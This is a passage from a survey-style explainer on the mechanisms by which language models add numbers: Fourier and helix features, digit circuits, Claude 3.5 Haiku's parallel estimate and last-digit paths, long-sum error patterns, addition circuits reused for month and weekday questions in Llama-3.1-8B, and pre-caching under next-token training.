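These features separate 95 easily from its neighbours but only barely from 85 and 105. Only the line separates 95 from 195, because the circles represent both numbers identically. So a model that adds this way should get the ones digit right more often than the tens digit. In GPT-J the features with longer periods are stronger, which would help with the tens digit.

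The evidence is weakest for the step that combines the two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the inputs of the most important neurons with waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, and these descriptions preserved about 75 percent of the performance. But they couldn't isolate the calculation that produces the sum's helix. They acknowledge that the clock method may be one of several. The sum's helix also had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

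A helix for the sum could also appear if the model looked the sum up in a table and wrote the result in its usual format for numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) similarly shows that models can learn similar number representations but differ fundamentally in functional structure. In models trained from scratch on addition, how text is split into tokens determines whether Fourier features appear.

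### Separate circuits for separate digits

Other evidence suggests that models handle the digits of a number separately. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found this in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, even though these models read a three-digit number as one token. Using three-digit sums without carries, the team rated each neuron by how well its activity distinguished the digit pairs in one column. A neuron for the ones column, for example, should respond similarly to 157 + 431 and 767 + 211, since both contain 7 + 1 in that column.

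They then swapped the values of one column's neurons between sums. In one example, while the model was computing 347 + 231 = 578, they overwrote its ones neurons with their values from 261 + 512 = 773, and the model answered 573. The table gives the share of additions in which a swap changed only the intended digit.

| Model | Ones | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
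| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The swaps often failed, especially in the largest model, even though the table uses the selection threshold that worked best for each circuit. The circuits are also large. In Llama 3 8B, about 60 percent of the MLP neurons per layer belonged to a digit circuit, compared with the 1.5 percent that Nikankin and colleagues needed. Still, when a swap did change the answer, it usually changed the intended column, which would be unlikely if the model did not process digits separately.

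Baeumel and colleagues also tested carries. They ran Llama 3 8B on 347 + 231 again, but gave the ones neurons their values from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. The answer would become 582 if those neurons also passed the carry to the tens, and 572 if they supplied only the ones digit. The probability of answers like 572 rose much more than that of answers like 582. So the model seems to determine the carry outside those neurons, whereas in the school method the ones column produces it.

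### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests how a model can get the tens digit right without a separate carrying step. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built a substitute for the model out of features, which are components that are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced which features influenced which. For 36 + 59, they found two paths that work in parallel:

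1. On the rough path, features for numbers of about the right size lead to one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This activates a feature for sums near 92.
2. On the exact path, features for the last digits lead to a table entry for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. This activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

The two results together favour 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. It is 3 away, and the next closest, 85, is 7 away. The model needs no separate carry because the rough sum already includes the ones digits.

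This method gives the right answer whenever the rough estimate is off by less than 5. A worse estimate can produce the same wrong answer as forgetting to carry the 1. For example, an estimate of 89 would lead to 85, the nearest number ending in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But when they traced the calculation in that conversation, they found the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while learning to add by whatever method lowered the loss. A model's description of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of its internal procedure.

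The trace describes the substitute, which only approximates the original model. Tracing also gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But they checked the table entry in the original model, using another text that required the same addition. Replacing the entry for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9 changed the last digit of the answer from 5 to 8, as expected.

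### Do these findings conflict?

Much of the disagreement is about description. Suppose a neuron is active whenever a sum $s$ ends in 5. In Nikankin and colleagues' terms it follows a heuristic, but the same pattern is also a sum of waves:

$$[\,s \text{ ends in } 5\,] = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\cos\frac{2\pi k(s-5)}{10}.$$

The left side is 1 if the sum ends in 5 and 0 otherwise. If we keep only the constant and the waves with periods 10, 5 and 2, the right side equals 0.6 for sums ending in 5 and at most 0.22 for all others. A neuron that ignores inputs below 0.3 would respond only to sums ending in 5. So a neuron can implement a heuristic using Fourier features. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that the neurons Llama-3.1-8B uses for addition are sparse and grouped by period, which fits both accounts.

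Baeumel and colleagues suggest that some heuristics are fragments of digit circuits. In a small exploratory check, they found a neuron for even results in the ones circuit and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit.

There are real differences to test, though. The neuron could hold a single table entry, read the period-10 feature of the sum, or follow a loose rule that training happened to produce. These possibilities predict different behaviour:

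| What the neuron does | Sums ending in 5 that activate it | After changing 36 + 59 to 37 + 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the entry for 6 + 9 | Only those with ones digits 6 and 9 | Switches off |
| Reads the period-10 feature of the sum | All of them | Stays on |
| Follows a loose rule | Most, with irregular gaps | Usually stays on |

An intervention would be more convincing than observing the neuron on different sums. Researchers could turn the first number's period-10 feature forward by one step and the second number's back by one step, leaving everything else unchanged. The ones digit of the sum stays the same, so a neuron that responds to the sum's feature should stay on, while one that stores a table entry should switch off.

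Researchers could test whether many neurons depend on one shared feature by removing the period-10 feature and checking whether all the neurons that respond to ones digits fail together. Kantamneni and Tegmark came close to this test, but they removed the whole helix from a number's vector, which took out all the periods and the line at once. This hurt performance about as much as removing the vector itself.

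Claude 3.5 Haiku's exact path uses two of these types in sequence, first a table entry for 6 + 9 and then a feature for sums ending in 5. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) warns that the singular phrase "the addition circuit" hides something important. The phrase can mislead in Claude's case because the model has two paths.

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) studied a related task, in which models decide whether, for example, 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m. They found that separate cues from the numbers and the units explained the models' choices better than conversion to a common unit did, but they caution that heuristic and exact computation "may coexist within the same LM".

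They also define a heuristic as a rule that, used alone, gives a wrong answer for some inputs. By that definition, each column of the school method of addition is a heuristic, because adding 6 and 9 isn't enough to solve 36 + 59. Finding partial rules inside a model therefore doesn't rule out an algorithm. The test is whether the parts combine to give the right answer every time, which the school method guarantees but a collection of small pushes towards likely answers does not.

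### Mistakes on long sums

Long sums are a harder test of the combination. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. They told the models to give just the answer, which rules out visible working but not hidden reasoning. All the set-ups that couldn't run code became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. The only one that could run code, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, did far better, but it sometimes failed to use the tool or copied its result wrongly.

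Most errors were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model adds digits with different place values, as if one number had shifted sideways. In a close carry error, it carries when a column adds to 9, or fails to carry when a column adds to 10.

| Model | Share of mistakes of these two kinds |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% |
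| Gemma 3 27B | 56% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carries, while most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's came from misaligning the numbers. The way numbers are split into tokens seems to affect the misalignment. GPT-5 reads long numbers in groups of three digits from the left, and it was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, which leaves no extra digits at the end. Small transformers also had trouble matching digits by place value in ordinary addition, and place-value markers helped them.

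The close carries are more informative about the procedure. Mistakes would cluster at 9 and 10 if the model estimated the size of the digits to the right, as on Claude 3.5 Haiku's rough path, because a small error in the estimate would change whether it carries. There is no obvious reason for them to cluster there if the model looked up each column in a table and passed on the carry.

A different explanation is that the model uses only the next column to predict a carry. If the two digits in that column add up to 9, whether it carries depends on the column after it, which the model doesn't use. Baeumel and two co-authors proposed this in earlier work on smaller models. The two explanations predict different results when the digits in the next column add up to 8 and receive a carry, which makes 9, or add up to 10 without one. The next column is then enough to determine the carry, so errors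 should occur only if the model relies on a rough estimate. Separating these cases from the other close carry errors would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Bie and colleagues found that close carry errors are largely independent of one another. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability $p$, it correctly answers a sum containing $n$ close carries with probability $(1-p)^n$. About a fifth of columns involve a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has about 15. If $p$ is 1 percent, the model would get about 86 percent of such sums right. The pattern fitted Gemma 3 27B best, while several other models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry.

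Long sums can also go wrong when the procedure is right but noisy. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with written reasoning switched on. They assume that small errors in attention build up over a long text, and that the model gives a wrong answer when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters, a noise rate $r$ and a number $q$ of directions in which errors can go. For a task of length $c$ with $q = 2$, it simplifies to

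$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

With $r = 0.0001$, this predicts a plateau followed by a steep fall. A constant chance of error per digit, set to give the same accuracy at 100 digits, predicts a more even decline:

| Digits | Accumulating noise | Constant chance of error per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 91% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

Raju and Netrapalli found that a constant chance of error fitted their results poorly. This doesn't necessarily contradict the pattern Bie and colleagues reported, which covers one kind of error in answers that don't show the working.

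The accumulating-noise formula fitted ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro to split the numbers into digits and follow set steps, the formula fitted again. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that the model normally chooses different algorithms for numbers of different lengths.

Newer models make far fewer mistakes. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested models on 220 problems, which were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits. The models could use up to 32,768 output tokens, which left room for written working. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All their mistakes were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Part of the improvement over Bie and colleagues' results may come from the extra room for working, and high accuracy alone can't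 show which procedure the models follow.

Mohsenvand also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to carry out one step of written arithmetic at a time. An outside program shows it a single column, writes down the digit and carry it returns, and moves on to the next. The full addition table has 242 cases, which are the school method's 200 plus those with blank cells. The model got every case right, so together with the program it can add numbers of any length. Without this set-up, the same model solved only 23 of the 220 problems. A network can therefore learn the table perfectly while the program keeps the columns aligned and passes on the carry, the two jobs that caused most of the errors in Bie and colleagues' tests.

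## Why would a model reuse one addition circuit for different tasks?

A model can save parameters by using one addition circuit for every task that involves adding, and that circuit can learn from all of those tasks. Ordinary text involves addition in sums such as 36 + 59, but also in working out which month comes six months after August or what the next row of a table should contain. Researchers have found that several such tasks depend on the same parts of a language model, but they haven't shown why.

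### Saved capacity and pooled signal

*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, attributes reuse to limited capacity. A model has a finite number of parameters for learning new abilities, so training favors using the same ones for related tasks.

Counting table entries shows roughly how much a model can save by reusing addition. Suppose a model has to add up to 24 months to a month, up to 14 days to a weekday and up to 48 hours to a time. Separate tables would need 12 × 24 + 7 × 14 + 24 × 48 = 1,538 entries. A model that can already add needs 43 entries to turn months, weekdays and hours into numbers, 48 to read words such as "six", and 126 to turn the sums back into answers, or 217 in total. Reusing a real circuit can save parameters in the same way, although real circuits aren't tables whose entries all take the same number of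 parameters.

Reusing one addition circuit makes the model compact, meaning it needs fewer parameters. Weight decay also favors reuse, even when the model has parameters to spare, because a shared circuit adds to the sum of squared weights only once.

Sharing can also make a circuit learn faster. If a share $f_i$ of the training text belongs to task $i$, and $L_i$ is the average loss on that task, the gradient for a weight $\theta$ is

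$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i f_i\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial \theta}.$$

A circuit that only handles months is trained only by month questions. One that also handles plain sums and tables is trained by all three, as long as they push its weights in similar directions. If plain sums are a hundred times as common as month questions, the model may have an addition circuit before month questions have had much effect. It would then only need to learn to convert months to numbers and back. Training would favor reuse for this reason even in a model with unlimited capacity. A transformer also applies the same weights at every token, so a circuit trained on one kind of text is available in all the others.

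### August becomes 8

The most detailed evidence comes from Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, published in May 2026, found that to work out which month is six months after August, Llama converts August to 8, adds 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 to February, all in one pass through its layers. Earlier research had found that language models place the months around a circle, so Llama might have added as small networks do, by starting at August and turning halfway round to February.

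The researchers first looked for the layer that combines the month with the number of months to add. They searched the 4,096-dimensional residual stream for up to 16 directions that held one of these two values. For example, they ran the model on "two months after April" and replaced the activations along the month directions with those from "six months after October". If those directions held only the month, the answer should change to December, two months after October.

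Just before the MLP in layer 18, this worked for 93 percent of test pairs. Just after it, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, but the researchers could swap the finished answer instead. They ran separate searches for weekdays, hours and plain sums, and found the same change at the same layer, though they couldn't isolate the two inputs as cleanly for plain sums.

They then patched between tasks in both directions:

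- Patching from "6+8=" into a month question should make the model answer February. At layer 18, such patches gave the predicted answer at least 40 percent of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, this was about as accurate as the unpatched model.
- Patching from "six months after August" into a plain sum should make the model answer 14. Patches from month questions gave the predicted sum in more than 60 percent of cases, if answers exactly 100 too high also count. They never made a month more likely.

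Patching from months into sums is the better test of whether the model uses ordinary addition. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so they would share a position on a 12-month circle. The patches produced different numbers, so layer 18 still represented 3 and 15 differently.

The answers that were 100 too high also fit this account. The circles at layer 18 have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which put 14 and 114 in the same place. Month questions don't need a hundreds digit, so the model may leave it unspecified.

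Llama does represent the months in a circle, but this circle seems to play no part in the addition. Probes detected it at the token that names the starting month. At the last token, where the model adds, they didn't reliably detect a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

### The same 28 neurons

A few neurons in layer 18 perform most of this computation. The researchers looked for neurons whose output pointed strongly along the directions that held the answer, and found 28 for plain sums, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in that MLP. The same method found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

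To test whether the tasks depend on these 28 neurons, the researchers switched off either them or all the other neurons in the same MLP. The table shows accuracy for additions of up to one full cycle (12 months, 7 days or 24 hours) and for plain sums of numbers up to 100.

| Task | Unchanged model | Only the 28 left on | Only the 28 switched off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
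| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |

For plain sums, most of the extra errors with only the 28 neurons left on came when both numbers were large, so the researchers may have missed some neurons with long periods.

A neuron in Llama multiplies two weighted sums of its input, so it can combine two numbers directly. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one weighted sum depends mainly on the starting month or time and the other on how much to add. One neuron, for example, combines a signal for starting times that are multiples of five with a signal for additions of 1, 6, 11 and so on. Neurons with the same period together give the sum's position on that period's circle. Switching off just the two neurons with period 2, which separate odd from even, made the model give more probability to months next to the right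 one.

The evidence that later layers read the sum from these circles is less complete. The researchers trained probes to find the circles in plain sums, then used the probes to set a different sum in month, weekday and hour questions. On average, the answers changed as predicted, but only when the circles were ten times their natural size, and even then the answers to some questions, such as "three months after January", hardly changed. Later layers may therefore also use information outside the circles, and Goodfire calls its account compelling but incomplete. *Algorithms in a real LLM*, a write-up on a personal website, reports repeating the steering with separate code. The steering produced the target answer in 65 percent of attempts for months, 55 percent for weekdays and 60 percent for plain sums, where chance was 4 percent.

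Weekdays fit the account least well. Patching worked best when the researchers numbered Monday as 5, while steering worked best when they numbered Saturday as 0. These numberings agree if the model ignores the tens digit, because counting from Monday as 5 makes Saturday 10. But the researchers don't claim to understand how Llama numbers the days.

### What the detour costs

Converting months to numbers and back makes some questions harder than they would be on a 12-month circle. Llama's accuracy falls sharply when the answer passes December, Sunday or midnight:

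| Task | Questions | All | Answer in the same cycle | Answer in a later cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 288 | 65.3% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 98 | 71.4% | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 1,152 | 70.8% | 100% | 60.6% |

Some of the later-cycle questions involve large numbers, which could be hard for other reasons. But the figures also imply that Llama gets only about two thirds of the questions right when it adds 12 months or fewer and passes December. If it were adding months on a circle, four months after November would be no harder than four months after June.

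Llama often adds correctly even when its final answer is wrong. For example, it gets "twenty months after October" wrong. When the researchers patched activations from month questions that Llama had missed into plain sums, the model gave the correct sum 63 percent of the time. In those cases, the mistake came in converting the sum to a month, such as 30 to June. The conversion doesn't seem to use a general rule for remainders, because Llama did worse when asked directly for a sum modulo 12.

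Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), another Goodfire team with some of the same researchers, later tested larger sums in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They asked Llama 1,074 month questions with sums up to 96. Llama correctly answered all the questions with sums up to 12, but only 36.3 percent of the full set.

They then fine-tuned the model on questions with sums up to 24. Training on the correct answers raised overall accuracy to 71.9 percent, with most of the gains on sums up to 36. In a separate run, they trained the model only to make its circles for the two inputs more regular, without using any answers. This worked about as well, raising overall accuracy to 73.3 percent.

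But when Todd and colleagues copied the more regular circles into the original model, accuracy rose only from 36.3 to 37.3 percent. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions that had changed most. Fine-tuning must therefore have changed something else that affected accuracy, which fits the earlier finding that the original model often already had the right sum.

Some of the errors on large sums have a cause other than the detour. To add 50 months on a 12-month circle, the model would first have to convert 50 to 2, but the number features it uses for addition don't have a period of 12. Questions that add a year or less are a fairer measure of the errors the detour causes.

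### Citations, tables and astronomical records

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses an addition feature in texts that don't look like sums. The feature it uses for 6 + 9 when it adds 36 and 59 is also active in academic citations, tables and astronomical records. In one set of records, earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the next began at minute 6, so the model predicted it would end at minute 45.

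In another text, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. Five features from plain sums reappeared here, alongside features for when the journal was founded. Replacing the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year to 1998, so the model was using the 6 + 9 feature to work out the date.

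Such citations are relatively common in the datasets that Lindsey and colleagues examined, so they could provide training for an addition circuit beyond what plain sums provide. This makes it more plausible that the circuit developed from the pooled training signal of different tasks, but the researchers didn't trace how the feature developed during training or establish how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

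### Symbols, words and code

The same sum can appear in symbols, in a word problem or in code. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether three Llama 3 models (about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) use the same neurons for all three formats. For each format, they ranked the MLP neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer. The overlap between formats was highest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and lower in larger sets.

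When the researchers compared the top 100 to 500 neurons in each layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, the shared neurons were enough to preserve nearly all the performance on addition. Performance dropped quickly when they removed the shared neurons. Random sets of the same size had much less effect in both tests.

Naganna and colleagues also tested problems that the model solved in code or words but not in symbols. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the formats use the same circuit and that failures come from differences in its activity.

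This experiment doesn't establish that conclusion, because both runs used the same numbers and the copied activity could have contained the finished answer. The corrections show that the model delivers its answers through the same neurons in each format, but it could still calculate them differently. The neurons' roles also matched only partly. For addition, 53.9 percent of the shared neurons followed exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats, though many others had some types in common.

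### Is limited capacity the cause?

These experiments show that models reuse circuits, but they don't test whether limited capacity is the reason. Goodfire offers that explanation but didn't vary the model's capacity or its mix of training tasks. Naganna and colleagues tested models of three sizes, but they compared formats within each model and didn't examine whether smaller models reuse circuits more.

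Capacity is scarce in large language models. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on random token sequences, which have no patterns to learn. As the datasets grew, the amount each model memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The figure depends on the set-up, and Song and Ye's small networks stored much less. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much.

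Llama seems to save few weights by sharing one addition circuit across tasks. The circuit's 28 neurons have about 344,000 weights, or 0.004 percent of the model. Three more sets of that size, for months, weekdays and hours, would add about a million weights, not counting the attention heads that bring the numbers together. But if the model has no spare capacity, even a small saving leaves room for something else that lowers the loss.

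Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text began to generalise once the dataset exceeded their capacity. They suggest, as "one theory", that a full model has to share information between examples. This is close to Goodfire's argument, but sharing information between examples isn't the same as using one circuit for several tasks.

Results from small networks suggest that limited capacity can help produce a general solution but isn't always necessary. For several moduli, Song and Ye found that the smallest networks to learn modular division had an estimated capacity slightly too small to store the table of training answers. Somewhat larger networks had room for the table but still learned the rule without delay. Each network learned only one task, so these experiments didn't directly test reuse.

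Llama's mistakes with months don't settle the question either. Month questions may be too rare in training for the model to learn to convert sums to months accurately, or the parameters needed for that may lower the loss more when used for something else. In either case, the model would add correctly and then name the wrong month.

### How to separate the two pressures

An experiment could vary capacity and training signal separately. Researchers could train small transformers from scratch on plain sums, month questions and random sequences to memorise, like those Morris and colleagues used in their tests. Morris and colleagues estimate that a model with a million parameters can store about 3.6 million bits. Each of their sequences contains 704 bits, so about 4,600 of them would fill 90 percent of the model's capacity. Adding them would reduce the spare capacity without changing the model's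 size or the arithmetic in its training data.

To vary the training signal, the researchers could keep the random sequences the same and change how often sums or month questions appear. They could measure reuse by patching between the two tasks, and by checking how much month accuracy falls when they switch off the neurons that matter most for sums. The two explanations predict different results:

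| Change | If saved capacity causes reuse | If pooled signal causes reuse |
|---|---|---|
| More random sequences to memorise | More reuse | Little change |
| More plain sums | Little change | More reuse |
| More month questions | Little change | Less reuse, because months can train their own circuit |

The runs would need to leave out weight decay, which encourages sharing even when the model has spare capacity. They would also need to keep the number of sums and month questions per training step fixed as random sequences are added. Otherwise, the sequences would weaken the training signal for those tasks as well as use up the model's capacity.

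## How can next-token training reward a result that is only needed later?

In "3+4+5=12", the loss at the equals sign can change what the model computes at the 4, because attention lets later tokens read the model's state at the 4. Training can therefore reward the model for computing the subtotal 7 early, since the subtotal would help it reach 12. The loss at the 4 doesn't reward this itself, because it depends only on how much probability the model gives the next token, which is a plus sign.

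Language models hold information about more than the next token. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used the state at a single token of GPT-J to approximate the model's predictions for later tokens, with more than 48 percent accuracy at some layers. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) found states that contain information about the whole future of a sequence. In ordinary text, this look-ahead seems to be short. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) trained probes on three open-weight models, and the probes predicted the token eight places ahead about as accurately as guesses from word frequencies.

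### How a later loss reaches an earlier token

Training minimises the sum of the losses at all tokens, $L = \sum_j L_j$. If $r_i$ is the residual stream at token $i$ in some layer, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial r_i} + \sum_{j>i}\frac{\partial L_j}{\partial r_i}.$$

The first term concerns the next token. The other terms exist because later tokens can attend to token $i$, so changing $r_i$ can also change the predictions made at those later positions.

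A made-up model of A+B+C shows both how this works and why it can be slow to start. Suppose the model writes $w(A+B)$ into its state at the token for B. At the equals sign, it multiplies that stored value by a second weight, $v$, and adds C. If the loss there is half the squared error, then

$$\text{loss} = \tfrac12 (vw-1)^2(A+B)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial w} = v(vw-1)(A+B)^2.$$

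For 3 + 4, with both weights at 0.1, the gradient for $w$ is about −4.9, so gradient descent increases $w$ even though $w$ has no effect on predicting the plus sign. If $v$ is 0, the gradient for $w$ is also 0, because the subtotal doesn't affect the prediction of any later token. Likewise, if $w$ is 0, the gradient for $v$ is 0. So the part that computes the subtotal and the part that reads it have to grow together from small nonzero values.

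A 2023 post, *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, set out this argument informally. It predicted that a model would give up some accuracy on the next token if that improved later predictions enough. Readers of the post pointed out that this trade-off arises only when capacity is limited. The post also noted that the training text is fixed, so a model can lower its loss by preparing for later text, but not by choosing words that would make the rest of the text easier to predict.

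### Three routes for the gradient

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, split the gradient into three parts, according to how it relates to one chosen state. They compare the ordinary gradient with the gradient after a stop-gradient, which leaves the state's value unchanged but lets no gradient pass back through it. If $L_j^{\text{sg}}$ is the loss at token $j$ with that block in place, then

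$$\nabla L = \underbrace{\nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\text{sg}}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j>i}\left(\nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}\right)}_{\text{pre-cached}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j}\nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}}_{\text{shared}}.$$

The blocked terms cancel, so the three parts always add up to the full gradient. For the state at the 4 in "3+4+5=12", they work as follows:

- The direct part rewards whatever in that state helps to predict the plus sign.
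- The pre-cached part rewards whatever later tokens read from that state, such as the subtotal.
- The shared part contains every gradient that changes the weights without passing through that state.

The model uses the same weights for every token. If they learn to add 3 and 4 where the next token is 7, they may also add them here, where the next token is a plus sign. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing.

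### Pre-caching or breadcrumbs?

Two of these ideas come from *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024), which examines why a model's states are useful for later predictions. Under pre-caching, the model computes something at one token because it is needed for a later prediction, even though it is irrelevant to the next token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best predict the next token are also the ones needed for later predictions, so the model prepares for them without any separate incentive.

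Predicting the answer in "36+59=95" could produce a breadcrumb if every digit is a token. To predict the 9, the model needs the carry from 6 + 9. If it gets the carry by working out that 6 + 9 is 15, it has also found the 5 that comes next.

Wu and colleagues test between the two hypotheses with myopic training. The network still reads its earlier states through attention, but the loss at each token sends no gradient back to them. In the made-up model above, $w$ would never change. Formally, weights $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if

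$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the average loss at token $i$, the last entry is the set of weights used at that token, and the others are the weights used at earlier tokens. In other words, no other weights would make better immediate predictions from the same earlier states. The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic network minus the loss of the best network of any kind. A small gap means that breadcrumbs are nearly enough.

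Myopic training still lets tokens share circuits, because they all use the same weights. So a small gap doesn't show whether a feature was useful for the immediate prediction or the network learned it from predictions at other tokens. The gap is also hard to measure exactly. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic gradient descent reaches a myopic solution, but only if the loss has a single minimum and meets some other conditions, which the losses of real networks don't.

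### A task that requires preparation

To see whether transformers can learn to pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues designed a task that is very hard without it. At each token $n$, the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch that is on with probability $p$. If the switch is off, the right output is $x_n$. If it is on, the right output is

$$y_n = \sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}),$$

a sum over the ten previous numbers. No token ever needs the sine of its own number. But a two-layer transformer can compute that sine in its first layer, and later tokens can then collect ten sines and add them in their second layer. A network that hasn't stored the sines has to compute a complicated function of ten numbers in one layer.

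The table shows the loss divided by $p$. A network that always outputs 0 would score 1.26.

| Probability that the switch is on | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The myopic networks did little or no better than always answering 0. Ordinary training succeeded even at $p$ = 0.01, where about 90 percent of the sines go unused by any later token. Probes confirmed that the ordinary networks computed each sine in advance. After the first layer, the state at each token contained the sine of that token's number. The sines of earlier numbers appeared only after the second layer. The probes couldn't have calculated the sines themselves, because they were weighted sums and $x$ has almost no linear relationship with $\sin(10x)$.

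### Multiplication

Long multiplication is a more natural test, because it involves many intermediate results. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the same design as GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019, on 10 million products of numbers with up to eight digits. They wrote all numbers with the ones digit first and padded them with zeros to the same length. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

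| Digits in the two numbers | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | 99% | 26% |
| 7 and 4 | 96% | 60% |
| 6 and 5 | 59% | 27% |

When the first number had no more than three digits, both kinds of network were nearly perfect, so pre-caching helped only on harder products. A network could pre-cache, for example, by starting to multiply digits while it reads the second number, even though this doesn't help it predict the next digit of an arbitrary number. The experiment doesn't show which intermediate results the ordinary networks stored, or where.

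In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros to a length of either five or ten. The longer padding helped the ordinary network, which got 99 percent of products of two five-digit numbers right, but reduced the myopic network's accuracy on these products from 39 to 5 percent. Wu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network learned to use the tokens for the extra zeros for additional computation. Training rewarded the myopic network only for predicting another zero at those tokens, and the longer input made the relevant digits harder to find.

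Large language models can also benefit from such filler tokens. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found that adding them improved answers to general questions and maths problems, and that models acquire this ability during pretraining. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that filler tokens raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition maths from 45 to 51 percent when it answered without written reasoning. These results show that models can do useful work at tokens where predicting the next token doesn't require it, but they may not have learned to do so through pre-caching, because circuit sharing could have the same effect.

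### How much preparation does ordinary text reward?

The gap was much smaller when Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of web text, each 64 tokens long.

| Network | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the next token, but reading the ordinary network's earlier states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

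Reading earlier tokens lowered the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training, so about 94 percent of the benefit of context didn't depend on pre-caching. The myopic network was slightly better at the start of a text, where there are few earlier states to read, but fell behind as the text went on.

The third row estimates how much accuracy on the next token GPT-2 gives up by preparing for later ones. The amount is very small: a network that could use the same earlier states but didn't have to prepare anything for later tokens had a loss only 0.02 lower. In a separate analysis of Pythia-410M, Wu and colleagues found that the gradient from immediate predictions was larger than the gradient from later ones throughout training.

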